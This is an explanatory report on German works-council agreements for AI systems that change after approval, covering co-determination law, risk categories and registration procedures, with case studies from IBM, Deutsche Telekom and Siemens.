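# Process-based agreements for AI systems that change after approval

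## What a process-based agreement is and how AI systems change

A process-based agreement is a workplace technology agreement that mainly specifies steps, deadlines and decision-makers. It sets out how the employer registers a system, who approves it, how the employer announces later changes and when the two sides must decide again. German employers and works councils developed such agreements for ordinary business software, much of it cloud software that the supplier updates continually. Some now apply them to artificial intelligence.

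### Works councils and co-determination

Employees in a German company elect a works council (Betriebsrat) to represent them to the employer. The council is separate from the trade unions and cannot call a strike, because the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, forbids industrial action between the council and the employer. The council instead has rights of participation, which vary considerably in strength. Under section 90, the employer must inform and consult the council about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", but may go ahead after hearing its objections. Where the council has the much stronger right of co-determination, the employer can act only with its agreement, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

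The two sides usually record their consent in a works agreement, a written contract that both sign. Under section 77 such an agreement applies "directly and mandatorily", so employees can rely on it even if their own contracts don't mention it. They can give up a right under it only with the works council's approval.

Section 87(1) no. 6 is the most important provision for software. It gives the works council co-determination whenever an employer introduces or uses technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of its staff. Read literally, this would cover time clocks and surveillance cameras but not most office programs. The courts read it far more broadly, applying it to any device objectively able to monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. According to the lawyers' network Ius Laboris, judges have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet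 and a company Facebook page. The law firm Luther considers this case law plainly wrong because it ends up covering all software and lets some works councils obstruct projects for the sake of it. The wording supports Luther's view, but the courts' reading has a practical advantage. An employer can change its intentions without changing the software, so a right that depended on intentions would be hard to enforce.

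The provision does not cover every use of AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, cites a January 2024 Hamburg labour court decision on employees who used ChatGPT through a web browser. If the employer cannot access the data that this use produces, it cannot monitor anyone with the tool, so it needs no consent under no. 6.

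When the employer and works council cannot agree on a matter under section 87, a conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle) decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chairperson together. If they cannot agree on one, the labour court appoints one. The committee decides by majority. The chairperson votes only after a tie and further discussion, so in practice the chairperson often decides the outcome. The employer pays the committee's costs. Either side can start the procedure alone, the committee can decide even if one side stays away, and its award takes the place of the missing agreement.

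So the works council can delay a system until there is an agreement or an award, but it cannot veto the system permanently. Its bargaining power comes from this delay. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, warns that committee proceedings often delay projects substantially, and that a works council may also ask a court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use.

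Parliament may change these rules. In July 2026 the governing coalition announced that it wants companies to introduce software and updates faster while respecting the works council's rights, and it asked employers and unions for proposals (Bundesregierung, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, 2026). The law firm Orrick expected implementation only in the medium term (*German Government Reform Package*, 2026). The union confederation DGB (2026) also wants to adapt the Act to AI, but it wants everyone concerned involved earlier and works councils given more means to check systems themselves. By December the employers' and union confederations had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

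### A rule for one product, and a procedure

Suppose a company and its works council sign this agreement: "The company may use MeetingNote 3 to transcribe meetings. The IT department deletes recordings after 30 days. The function that measures each speaker's talking time stays off." Anyone can check whether the company keeps to this. Then the supplier releases version 4, which also lists who promised to do what and who missed the deadline. The agreement was written for version 3 and doesn't mention this function, so the parties either negotiate again or argue about whether the agreement extends to it.

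In the procedure that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, the employer fills in a system profile (Steckbrief), a standard form giving the system's purpose, how it works, the data it processes, its expected effects and a provisional risk category. The profile determines which route the system takes, from simple notice to formal approval. The agreement can also set criteria for which changes must involve the works council again, and exempt trivial ones such as bug fixes. The list of missed deadlines would be checked against those criteria, and nobody would have to rewrite the agreement first.

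A flexible procedure bans nothing on its own, so a tired or badly advised committee could approve the measurement of talking time, which the invented rule bans outright. A process-based agreement may therefore also contain fixed limits, which are rules that apply whatever the outcome of the procedure.

Employer-side and union-side publications both recommend procedures for AI, but for different reasons. Gehrmann and colleagues, writing for an employer-side association, care most about speed, because AI tools date quickly and companies want to adapt them without long negotiations. Ranft and Wannöffel (2026), in *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model agreement from the joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall, base their case on AI's opacity. In conventional software, developers write the rules, and the same input gives the same output. An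 AI model derives its rules from data, and often even its developers cannot fully trace why it produced a given result. Ranft and Wannöffel conclude that works councils and in-house experts should focus more on accompanying AI's introduction than on examining the algorithm. The consensus between the two sides is limited, because an employer who wants speed will lose patience with a procedure that takes months, while a works council that cannot inspect the model has good reason to want a thorough one.

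### The cycle of steps

Agreements differ in detail, but full procedures have the same stages. A hypothetical insurance company wants an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' emails.

1. The employer registers the assistant by submitting a system profile.
2. The parties classify it, and the risk category decides how much review it gets.
3. The works council, or a committee acting for it, approves the assistant. The version, configuration and use that it accepts become the approved baseline.
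4. When something is about to change, the employer announces it.
5. The reviewers compare the changed assistant with the baseline and decide whether this is a material change, one that needs a new review or approval under the agreement.
6. If it is, they approve the assistant again, which creates a new baseline, or the employer withdraws the change. Withdrawal can mean a rollback, that is, a return to the earlier version or the removal of a function.

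After that, the procedure pauses until the next announcement. Between the fourth and sixth steps, the company may want to run the changed assistant (provisional use), and the agreement has to specify whether this is allowed.

Every step from the fourth onward depends on somebody knowing that a change is coming. People usually know in advance about a new payroll program, but whether they know about a change to an AI system depends on what is changing and who is changing it.

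### Four ways an approved AI system changes

The insurer's assistant consists of a model, standing instructions, and connections to other programs and data sources. People use its output for some purpose. Any of these parts, the users, or the purpose can change while the rest stays the same.

The supplier may replace or update the model. Suppose the assistant runs on the supplier's servers, and one weekend the supplier switches to a newer model. On Monday the clerks see the same window, but the drafts are shorter and recommend rejecting more claims. The employer can find out about the switch only if the supplier announces it, the contract lets the employer choose the model version, or somebody notices the difference in the drafts. Ordinary cloud software also changes on the supplier's schedule, but new functions there tend to appear in a menu or the release notes, while a replaced model can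 do the same job differently under the same name.

Somebody may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data to change its behaviour. The insurer might train its assistant on several thousand emails by its fastest clerks. It would know the date, data and purpose of the training, but could not tell from these what else had changed. The assistant may, for example, also have picked up the clerks' habit of skipping a question. The training data can concern the works council too. Gehrmann and colleagues note that AI applications typically store large amounts of what employees type as training data, and that it is legally unsettled whether an employer may evaluate this material to check performance. They suggest that the employer promise not to. If the supplier does the fine-tuning, the employer knows as little about the changes as it does with any other supplier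 update.

Third, someone can change the system's instructions, tools or data sources without changing the model. For example, an administrator at the insurer might connect the assistant to the log of which clerk answered which email, so that it can find earlier correspondence. The assistant can then also report who dealt with the fewest customers last week. The employer can in principle see such a change, since its own staff made it. But in an organisation this large, a department head may add a data source in ten minutes without telling central IT, let alone the works council. The employer may never see instructions that the supplier has built into the product.

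Changes of this kind bear directly on section 87(1) no. 6 because they can enable a system to do monitoring that it couldn't do before. Gehrmann and colleagues take the employer-side view that an AI component added to a central platform, such as Microsoft's office suite, usually needs no separate co-determination, since the parties can settle the matter for the platform as a whole. This view is convincing for a component that does nothing new with employees' data, but much less so for one that makes it possible to compare employees for the first time.

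Finally, people may use the assistant for a new purpose without any change to its version, settings or contract. Before the annual appraisals, a team leader at the insurer asks it to summarise each clerk's emails and point out weaknesses. The personnel department and the works council probably do not know about this unless the company examines its usage logs, which raises further questions about monitoring.

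A change in use can nevertheless have larger legal consequences than a new model. General assessment criteria need the works council's approval under section 94 of the Act, and guidelines for selecting employees for dismissal need it under section 95. According to Covington, an assistant that answers questions and helps with drafting would not typically trigger section 95, while a tool that filters employees for redundancy could. A manager can switch a general-purpose assistant from the first use to the second by typing a different request. A procedure that reacts only to version numbers will miss this change, so the approved baseline has to include the system's purpose.

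### Voluntary framework, compulsory consent

Neither side can force the other to set up such a cycle for all the employer's AI systems. An agreement that does so is a framework agreement, which covers many present and future systems instead of one named product. Gehrmann and colleagues class a framework agreement that is independent of any particular AI tool as voluntary under section 88 of the Act. That section contains an open list of subjects for voluntary agreements, such as accident prevention and environmental measures. The wording of section 87(1) no. 6 suggests why a framework agreement is voluntary. It gives the works council an enforceable right over the introduction and use of a device, but when the parties negotiate general steps for tools that nobody has chosen yet, there is no device to introduce.

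If the insurer and its works council cannot agree on a framework, the conciliation committee acts only if both want it to, and its award binds them only if both accept it. But if they cannot agree on the email assistant, which can monitor the clerks, either side can call the committee alone, and the award is binding. An employer that refuses a framework therefore still has to seek the council's consent, negotiating separately over the assistant and each later tool.

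The works council's consent is still required after a framework is signed, and the framework sets how and in what form the council gives it. Employers sign to get systems running sooner, and works councils sign to get information and influence while plans can still change. The arrangement lasts only as long as both find it worthwhile. Either party can terminate a works agreement with three months' notice unless they have agreed otherwise. Under Section 77, the old provisions then stay in force until a new agreement replaces them, but only on matters where a conciliation award could have replaced an agreement between the parties. A purely voluntary duty, such as a promise to announce even minor updates, can lapse unless the parties have agreed that it will continue.

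### Why the evidence is mostly German

The best-documented agreements of this kind come from German companies that are not typical even of Germany. Ranft and Wannöffel describe Deutsche Telekom, where management and employee representatives worked out an AI manifesto, a roadmap and an "agile" works agreement on IT. They add that Telekom's methods depend on joint committees and constant dialogue, while works councils in small and medium-sized firms often lack the time to study the technology. Only a fraction of German companies have any internal rules on AI. Ranft and Wannöffel also report survey research by Martin Krzywdzinski and Philip Wotschack of the Weizenbaum Institute, which found cooperative relations over AI in about half of the companies surveyed, mostly larger ones in fields such as information technology and finance. In the other half, more often smaller firms in manufacturing,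 transport and logistics, management did not regularly involve the works council. The published cases come largely from companies where the two sides were already on good terms, so they are weak evidence of how well a procedure works between parties who distrust each other.

Applying the German experience abroad is harder still. A German employer that skips a step risks an injunction, and one that refuses to negotiate over a system that can monitor employees faces a binding award. Where employees have no comparable right of consent, a company could copy the system profile, the committee and the deadlines and still ignore them whenever they became inconvenient, unless a contract, a collective agreement or a regulator required it to follow them.

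## What procedures can replace and what has to stay fixed

Norwegian and British unions began negotiating procedures for new technology in the 1970s. British employers did not need a works council's consent and faced no binding award, so the British agreements show how much a procedure can achieve when unions have little besides their own strength to enforce it.

### Norway and Britain

In 1975 Norway's union confederation LO and the national employers' confederation signed an agreement covering computer-based systems in general, rather than any particular machine. Managers had to tell the shop stewards, the unions' elected representatives at the workplace, about a planned system before carrying out their decision. They had to explain it in language that non-specialists could understand and give the stewards access to the documentation. Employees could also elect a steward specifically for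 data systems. The agreement mainly gave stewards information and time to object. Two years later parliament wrote similar duties into the Work Environment Act. In other countries too, reports by national commissions on new technology often led to legislation, according to *International experiences with technological change* (Deutsch, 1986).

In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national union federation, urged unions in 1979 to negotiate "new technology agreements". The government replied in parliament that these were "best left to negotiation between employers and trade unions" (Hansard, 1979). *Trade Unions, Redundancies and New Technology Agreements* (Maree, 1984) reprints the TUC's checklist for negotiators, whose first principle was that change must be by agreement. Some of its points were procedural, such as a regular flow of information and joint reviews of progress.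 Others concerned results, namely that workers should share the benefits fairly and that management should not use the technology to monitor them more closely.

Maree also reports a survey from about 1982 of 225 agreements by the Labour Research Department, a research body close to the unions. More than half allowed further installations only with the union's agreement or after the negotiating procedure was exhausted. More than half also required management to give detailed information about the impact of any additional technology. As for results, 26% of the agreements ruled out compulsory redundancies, another 22% ruled out all redundancies and 8% ruled out any job losses. Only about a quarter protected workers against monitoring by machines, mostly by banning it and otherwise by requiring the union's permission.

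Because of the "or" in the clause on further installations, an employer that attended every meeting and conceded nothing had still exhausted the procedure and could then install the equipment. The survey also collected 163 questionnaires from workplaces, and about a third reported that new technology had led to job losses. Maree's figures don't show whether those workplaces had job security clauses, so we can't use them to judge how well the clauses worked. The sample leans heavily towards office staff, with only eight agreements from machining, assembly and other manual work.

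Robin Williams and Fred Steward concluded in 1985, from a sample of 240 British agreements, that both the number of agreements and their content fell short of what the TUC had wanted. 89% of the agreements covered a single union, even though the changes would affect members of others. *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain* (*Journal of Industrial Relations*, 1982) gives one reason, which is that most unions treated the agreements as productivity deals and not as a way to gain a say in running the company. The exceptions were a few white-collar unions with unusual bargaining power.

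Union power then shrank across the economy. According to the TUC, the share of workers in a union fell from 54% in 1979 to 23.5% in 2016, and the share covered by collective bargaining fell from over 70% to 26.3%. When the unions weakened, there was no conciliation committee to back up a British procedure. GMB, a large general union, now plans to develop resources to help its representatives bargain over AI (GMB, 2026).

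### When a procedure should work

The theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and others developed from the 1980s, explains that people agree on procedures because nobody can list everything that may happen during a long contract. *Stable Agreements*, a paper on agreements that people make before advanced AI exists, separates two forms of this problem. Under uncertainty, the parties know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, while under indeterminacy they don't even know the possible outcomes. An employer whose AI supplier has announced a new model for either spring or autumn faces uncertainty about the date. It also faces indeterminacy about what the model will be able to do, which no list of permitted functions can solve.

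When the contract has no answer, it matters who decides. The insurance company with the email assistant must spend €60,000 to adapt it to a new model and expects a benefit of €100,000. Suppose the works council can refuse consent after the company has spent the money, and uses this to win concessions worth half the benefit. The company keeps €50,000, less than it spent. If it foresees this, it won't start, although the project was worth €40,000 to the two sides together. If the company has the last word instead, clerks have good reason not to help improve the assistant, because they may spend weeks correcting its drafts only for the next version to replace them.

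Deadlines, criteria for refusal and a neutral chairperson all reduce what either side can extract at the last minute. But they only help if the parties can recognise a change they couldn't describe beforehand and prove to an outsider that it happened. A new payroll module easily meets both conditions, but a model that the supplier replaces overnight under the same name may not.

Legal theory starts instead from the limits of what a legislator can know. The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner argued in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) that the state often understands too little about a company or a market to prescribe good results, but can regulate who takes part in decisions there, what information they receive and how they settle disputes. He called this reflexive law. One of his examples was collective bargaining, where labour law organises the negotiations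 and leaves most of the outcome to the parties. The approach depends on the law giving them roughly equal bargaining power, which the German Works Constitution Act tries to do. Section 87 does not set how much monitoring is acceptable but refers disputes to the conciliation committee, on which section 76 gives both sides equal numbers.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compare three ways to regulate companies. A regulator can prescribe a technology, set a target for the result, or require each company to analyse its own risks, plan precautions and monitor them, as food producers must do for contamination. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the third approach where companies differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator cannot easily measure the result. AI at work fits both conditions. However, someone must be able to judge whether the plans are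 good, and the approach works better the more the company's interests coincide with the regulator's aims.

This last condition is the best guide to what a procedure can replace. A food producer that poisons its customers loses them, so it has its own reasons to plan well. The insurer and its clerks also both want an assistant that doesn't invent policy terms, so a joint procedure for checking accuracy has a good chance of working. Their interests diverge when the assistant can identify the slowest clerk. The insurer may profit from knowing who that is, and planning duties alone do little to discourage it from finding out.

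### Keeping the forms

An employer can follow every step of a procedure and still get whatever it wants. It can describe a system vaguely, submit thirty system profiles in a week, or bring six specialists to a meeting with one overworked works councillor. Each approval is valid and the files look in order. This can happen without bad faith. According to Seibold and Grasy's (2022) case study of IBM in Germany, *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, the works council there has too many IT systems to study them all closely.

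The negotiators may also have no control over the decision. In Maree's summary, John Bratton and Jeremy Waddington criticised the British agreements because unions bargained at the plant while head office decided on investment. When a supplier updates a system, the people who decide work for a different company.

The usual reply is to combine the procedure with fixed limits. The parties can write these limits without mentioning any technology if they regulate what the employer may do to employees rather than what the software contains. One of the British agreements from around 1982 prohibited using information to measure work, monitor employees' performance or discipline them unless the union had agreed beforehand. It was written with the office computers of the time in mind, but the same wording would cover a language model. Grasy takes the same approach in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide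 for works councils from the metalworkers' union IG Metall. In the foreword, the union's chair, Christiane Benner, describes a framework agreement as setting out both the red lines and how companies must develop and introduce AI.

A works council needs bargaining power only once to secure a fixed limit, when the parties sign. Afterwards an individual employee can rely on the limit in court, even if the council has lost its best people. In Germany, a limit on technical monitoring also remains in force after the agreement is terminated, until a new agreement replaces it. However, fixed limits do little for a workforce that never had any bargaining power, and an employer strong enough to abuse a procedure may also be strong enough to refuse a limit.

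Fixed limits have drawbacks for employees too. A complete ban on individual data would stop the insurer from noticing that one clerk receives twice as many complaints as anyone else and needs help. Many agreements therefore allow exceptions if both sides consent to them separately.

### Limits in German IT agreements

*Machine Learning Anwendungen in der betrieblichen Praxis* (Thieltges, 2020) examines 29 workplace agreements from companies and public administrations, chosen because they regulate data analysis. They come from the collection of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is linked to the German trade unions, and are not a representative sample. None was written for machine learning, so they are a good test of whether limits for older software still make sense for AI.

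A chemical company's 2016 agreement permits analyses that combine anonymised data from at least seven employees, as well as analyses for legal requirements, payroll checks and system security. A minimum group size is supposed to prevent anyone from inferring an individual's performance from an average. A publishing and printing company's 2017 agreement sets the minimum at five. The employer may analyse individuals and smaller groups for business purposes but not to monitor performance or behaviour, unless a separate agreement allows it. Thieltges points out that "business purposes" could cover a great deal, including tracking individuals and feeding the data into a scoring model. A precise list of purposes would be safer.

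Some agreements are much stricter. One in the banking sector allows analyses of employee data only where the law or a supervisory authority requires them, and prohibits collecting data just because they might be useful later. Thieltges notes that this practically rules out data mining, which usually needs continuous access to data. A business services company listed every permitted analysis of personal data in an annex, with its purpose, data fields, filters and recipients. It also banned using other programs to analyse the data. Such a list is easy to check, but an employer that wants to use AI productively will soon want to change it, and the parties will again have to negotiate product by product.

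The most instructive example for AI is a software company's 2018 agreement on its "data lake", a store that continually takes in data from many sources. The agreement forbids combining non-personal data to identify people. It also states that the data lake contains no personal data and that the company therefore needn't anonymise what it imports. Thieltges rejects this conclusion because software can link separate details to one person once enough of them accumulate. The ban still makes sense as the technology improves, but the assumption that the data lake contains no personal data becomes less true every year.

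Even a well-drafted ban is difficult to enforce. A manager who may lawfully see a report can use it to judge an employee, and Thieltges warns that the employee will struggle to prove it. Some agreements therefore set out the consequences of a breach. A wholesaler must reverse employment measures based on data that it obtained in breach of the agreement. The business services company must also compensate employees for any disadvantage and, in case of doubt, prove that it obtained the data properly.

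Thieltges also observes that software suppliers are not bound by works agreements, so their changes can undermine the rules. To address this, the chemical company's agreement lets the company keep using a changed system while the two sides deal with the change, but forbids it from using anything it learns in the meantime to justify measures against employees.

### The banned category at IBM

IBM's German holding had about 7,000 employees when its management negotiated over AI with the group works council, which represents staff across five companies. In 2019 IBM wanted to introduce a system worldwide that suggests pay rises to managers. Difficult talks about a pilot agreement convinced the council that separate agreements would not be enough for all the AI systems to come. The council had good experience with a framework agreement on IT and wanted one for AI as well.

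The council prepared by collecting statements that management could hardly reject. These included IBM's own principles on trust and transparency and an EU expert group's ethics guidelines, which an Italian IBM employee had helped write. Frank Remers, who chaired the council, told Seibold and Grasy that "the trick" was to quote the employer and its global chief. The council linked these principles to its main demand, that a human must always make the final decision.

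A ban was much harder to get. The agreement sorts AI systems into five risk categories, and IBM may not introduce systems in the highest, such as those that decide on personnel measures for individual employees. Management resisted for a long time because it didn't want any category that amounted to a prohibition, but it eventually signed.

IBM management's resistance to the ban is a good argument that fixed limits add something. If management had expected the approval procedure to keep such systems out, it would have lost nothing by accepting the ban. It gave up the chance of getting one approved later, perhaps by a weaker works council. Other employers may be less willing to do that than IBM, which sells AI. Both sides knew that IBM could present the agreement to German customers as a model for using its products with the works council's consent.

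The ban also depends on judgement, because the works council assigns the category after the employer answers a structured set of questions. The agreement has no fixed definition of AI. According to Remers, the two sides assess together whether something counts as AI, and the council's vote decides in case of doubt. When Seibold and Grasy published their study in November 2022, IBM had introduced no high-risk AI in Germany and nobody had needed the agreement, so the ban had never stopped a system.

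### How an update can breach a fixed limit

Suppose the insurer's agreement prohibits performance monitoring and reports on groups of fewer than seven, and requires a human to make the final decision. The supplier then installs a more capable model. Nobody changes the agreement, the access rights or the data.

The old model could find an email and draft a reply, while the new one can read ten thousand emails and tell a team leader which clerks seem to have trouble with difficult customers. Grasy's guide warns that the usual tools of IT agreements, such as lists of permitted data, access rights and interface restrictions, often no longer suffice for AI, because conventional systems reproduce stored information while AI systems create new content. The assessment of the clerks wasn't stored anywhere until the team leader asked for it, so no access right could protect it. A ban on certain named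 reports would miss this case. A general ban on performance monitoring covers it, but the works council may never hear of the team leader's question.

The minimum group size can fail if someone subtracts one report from another. For example, the assistant reports that seven clerks answered an average of 40 emails yesterday, or 280 in total. It then reports an average of 41 for the same seven plus Ms Weber, or 328 in total, so Ms Weber answered 48. Both reports respect the minimum of seven, but together they reveal one person's output. Designers can prevent such overlaps in a program with a few standard reports. This is harder with an assistant that accepts any question in ordinary language, and a better model might do the subtraction without being asked. The limit should therefore apply to what someone can work out from several answers together, as the data lake agreement does for identifying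 people.

An update can openly breach the rule on human decisions, for instance if the assistant starts sending replies by itself. It can also undermine the rule while a clerk still clicks "send" every time. If the drafts become more convincing and the insurer raises the daily target because work goes faster, the clerk may stop reading them properly. Seibold and Grasy stress that people must be able to understand an AI system's suggestions and raise reasoned doubts about them. To make this possible in practice, the rule would have to guarantee clerks enough time for each case and no disadvantage for rejecting a draft.

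Limits on what the employer does with information are the most robust. If only a manager can issue a warning or dismiss someone, no update can do either. A manager can still break such a limit unknowingly if the new model works data about a clerk's speed into a neutral-sounding summary and the manager bases a warning on it. The business services company's rule on proof would help here, because the employer would have to find out where the summary came from before it could defend the warning.

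## Registering systems and sorting them by risk

A works council can hold an AI system to a fixed limit only if it knows the company uses the system. The council learns this when the employer registers the system. The council and the employer then sort systems by risk, because a large company introduces far more software than a few elected employees can study. This problem led the group works council at Deutsche Telekom to redesign its whole procedure.

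### Advance approval at Deutsche Telekom

Under its old procedure, Telekom, which employs more than 91,000 people in Germany, sent the works council an extensive catalogue of information on each planned IT system, with annexes on security, data protection, ergonomics and accessibility. Bargmann (2022) reports in *Gute IT digital mitbestimmen*, a case study for the Hans Böckler Foundation, that the council's IT committee had six weeks to examine these files and clear up its questions. Some meetings covered more than 100 items, which works out to over three files per working day.

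In 2022 the committee regularly dealt with up to 150 items in a meeting. In an eight-hour meeting without a break, 150 items would get 3.2 minutes each. Nobody can read a data protection statement in that time, so the committee has to know beforehand which items it will discuss.

The old procedure also brought the works council in too late. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the committee, recalls that developers came to see the council as the people who stopped them just before they finished. By then the council had little time to suggest changes or alternatives.

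Telekom piloted a new procedure from November 2018 and adopted it in March 2021 as a framework agreement for the whole group. The agreement sets general rules for every IT system, so nobody has to negotiate them again for each product. It excludes monitoring of performance and behaviour. The employer must anonymise personal data before analysing it, and may only analyse groups of more than five employees. The employer may use log data only for data protection and IT security. Staff may see only the employee data they need for their own work.

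A new system then goes through these steps:

1. As soon as the requirements are clear, the department that wants the system fills in a system profile. It describes the system and its purposes, and either assures the works council that the system complies with the general rules or explains why it has to deviate from them.
2. The employer checks the profile for anything that the two sides need to settle, such as personal data, accessibility, training or possible job losses.
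3. If neither side finds anything, the profile becomes an annex to the framework agreement. The employer doesn't have to wait for a decision, because the works council approved all conforming systems when it signed the framework.
4. If there is something to settle, each side names negotiators, who record the result in the profile.
5. If the finished system turns out to differ from its profile in a way that needs action, the works council can use its veto. The dispute can end with the removal of functions.

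Some systems can never conform. Software for managing employees' performance, for example, is useless without performance data, so it needs a separate agreement. A second agreement, from July 2021, covers updates that suppliers make on their own schedule.

Advance approval lets the committee spend less time on ordinary systems and more on difficult ones. If 130 of the 150 items conform and the committee spends one minute on each, it has 350 minutes left for the other 20, or 17.5 minutes each. These numbers are invented. The danger is that a system with a misleading profile would be among the 130 and get only one minute of the committee's time.

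The works council knew this, and in internal discussions its members doubted whether they could rely on the employer's assurance. They accepted the idea only together with the veto and a procedure for disputes. The talks with the employer went largely without conflict, and the two sides argued mostly about wording. Bargmann attributes this to their compatible interests, since management also wanted clear rules and fast development.

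The works council and the employer used to email long Excel lists back and forth. Both now use one system, built on the project management software Jira, which prevents the employer from submitting incomplete information and reminds both sides of deadlines. Mathias Schmidt, the committee's deputy chair, says the change overwhelmed some works councillors, who had to learn a new procedure and new software at the same time. Some feared losing co-determination rights. Schmidt admits that the council clearly underestimated how much training its own people would need.

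A year after the agreement, Bargmann found the first experiences very positive, with clearer rules and a high level of trust, though everyone was still learning. This assessment relies on interviews with two works council members and an official of the service union ver.di, all from the employees' side. Bargmann gives no figures on how often the council used its veto or how many profiles turned out to be wrong.

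Bargmann also points out a way that assurances can be wrong even when given in good faith. Standard business software rarely meets the official ergonomics standards, and some of the world's leading suppliers give little attention to the legal requirement to build data protection into their designs. A department that buys such a product and ticks "complies" may believe that it does. Telekom can correct software that it develops itself, but it has much less influence over software that it buys. Most companies buy their AI models, so their assurances will often depend on what the supplier has told them.

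### Five categories at IBM

At Telekom the employer sorts the systems and the works council can object. At IBM's German holding the works council does the sorting, based on the employer's answers to a questionnaire. The AI agreement dates from 2020, according to Remers (2023), in *Chancen nutzen, Risiken abwägen*, a presentation by the council's chair. The questions follow the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, which cover human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency and fairness, among other things. From the answers the works council judges what the system could do for and to employees. Seibold and Grasy describe the consequences of each category:

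| Category | Systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | AI that does not monitor behaviour or performance | Review and entry in a list on the intranet |
| 2, low risk | For example, AI whose information goes only to the employee and their manager | Review and entry in the same list |
| 3 and 4, medium and high risk | AI with greater risks for employees | Detailed rules in a protocol note or a longer agreement |
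| 5, very high risk | For example, AI that decides on personnel measures for individuals | Ban, which management long resisted |

The low rating of the category 2 example is surprising, because an employee's manager usually assesses the employee, so information that goes only to the manager can still do a lot of harm. The rating makes sense if the council worries most about data spreading through the company, but other works councils should be cautious about copying it.

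The agreement has no fixed definition of AI, but this does little harm because the two sides can use the same categories for software that contains no AI. A definition can cause trouble, as it did at Siemens. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024), in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, a study of four companies, report that the Siemens works council suspected that software for selecting apprentices used AI, but the personnel department could not provide the information needed to settle the matter. Management wanted to reserve the term for self-learning systems, denied that the software was AI, and on this basis disputed the council's right of co-determination. It later had to admit that nobody had looked into the matter closely and that it had been glad to hear from the manufacturer that no AI was involved. The software divided applicants into suitable and unsuitable,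 which affects them whether or not it uses AI.

IBM also has an ethics council. AI specialists sit on it with senior people from the personnel department, the works council and the body that represents severely disabled employees. They advise on new systems, mediate in conflicts and monitor whether the company keeps to its principles. The works council insisted on senior managers because it wanted the ethics council's advice to have an effect. The union would like to add somebody from outside the company. The ethics council cannot replace binding decisions, for which IBM's older framework agreement on IT provides a conciliation committee with a chairperson chosen in advance.

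Employees can also report suggestions that make no sense, and they have a right to have obviously wrong recommendations corrected. The works council could use these reports to notice when a system no longer fits its risk category.

No high-risk AI was in use in Germany by November 2022, so the ethics council had mostly held theoretical discussions. The two sides had planned to revise the agreement after a year but saw no reason to change anything. According to Remers, in September 2023 the AI agreement existed alongside the IT framework, protocol notes on individual systems, and separate agreements on data lakes and on investigations involving employee data. The consent procedure comes from the IT framework, which the two sides had used for many years, but the five categories were still largely untested in 2022.

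IBM's works council was also unusually well prepared to classify AI because its working group included three software developers. A council without developers may get the same answers from the employer but understand much less of them.

### Traffic lights

Gehrmann and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme with three levels, which many German IT agreements already use. The employer only has to inform the works council before introducing a green system, which has minimal risk. A yellow system, with limited risk, needs the approval of a special AI committee. A red system needs the approval of the central works council, which represents employees across the whole company.

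Colours are easy to understand, but they have important consequences. A committee cannot conclude a works agreement. It can approve a system only through an informal arrangement with the employer, so its approval doesn't give employees rights they can enforce directly.

A system's colour can also determine whether the works council gets an outside expert. Under section 80 of the Works Constitution Act, an expert always counts as necessary when the council has to assess AI, although the two sides must still agree on the person and the cost. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that agreements instead tie the need for an expert to the risk category. This would save money on trivial tools, but if the employer wrongly marks a system green, the council may lose the expert who could have found the mistake. It would be safer to let the council consult an expert about the category itself.

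The EU's AI Act imposes duties according to a system's risk, and Gehrmann and colleagues recommend recording its risk classes in works agreements. Their red category consists of "high-risk" systems. At work, the Act generally puts a system in this class if the supplier intends it to select applicants, influence promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks on the basis of personal traits, or monitor and evaluate people. German co-determination instead depends on what a system is able to do. An email assistant that stores what every clerk types may be low-risk under the Act and still be able to monitor the clerks. If the parties copied the EU classes without adding a question about monitoring, they could mark the assistant green although the works council has a right of consent.

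### What the forms contain

A system's classification can only be as good as the information on its registration form. At Heidelberg Materials, a building materials company, this form is a profile that records which software the employer is introducing, where and when, which employees it affects, what personnel measures will follow, and which data the system processes and where. Grasy and colleagues report that the works council gets involved earlier than the form requires, while the company is still comparing suppliers' offers, so the council can say which product it would reject. Both the council and the data protection officer have to approve a system, and each tells the other about any new system they hear of.

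As the two sides gained experience, approval times at Heidelberg Materials for complex systems such as Microsoft 365 fell from at least 12 months to six to eight months. Simpler systems take three months. The study attributes the improvement to continuous and trusting cooperation, so a company that copied the agreement without that cooperation should not expect the same result. Six months is still a long time for an AI product, because the supplier may have changed it several times by then.

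Siemens has a more detailed form for AI, the "AI-Card", which documents what an AI application does. The head of its AI laboratory proposed the cards, and the works council got ethical questions added and the cards extended to the whole company. Each card has 14 headings in three blocks. One block covers the supplier, the algorithms and the training data. Another covers use, including which human decision the application supports, how many people it affects, and whether it is a demonstration, a pilot or a full roll-out. The last covers risks, including biased data, possible misuse and whether people can correct automatic decisions.

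One of the most useful questions on the card is what the application should not be used for. Descriptions of the intended purpose tend to be short and sound harmless. Listing unsuitable purposes makes whoever fills in the card think about what else the system could do, and the works council can later compare actual use with the list.

When the study appeared in February 2024, Siemens had no works agreement that secured the AI-Cards. They were an established practice that depended on management's cooperation. The works council had tried to get a framework agreement on AI, and one of its committee spokesmen expected management to take the subject seriously only once the EU's rules became law.

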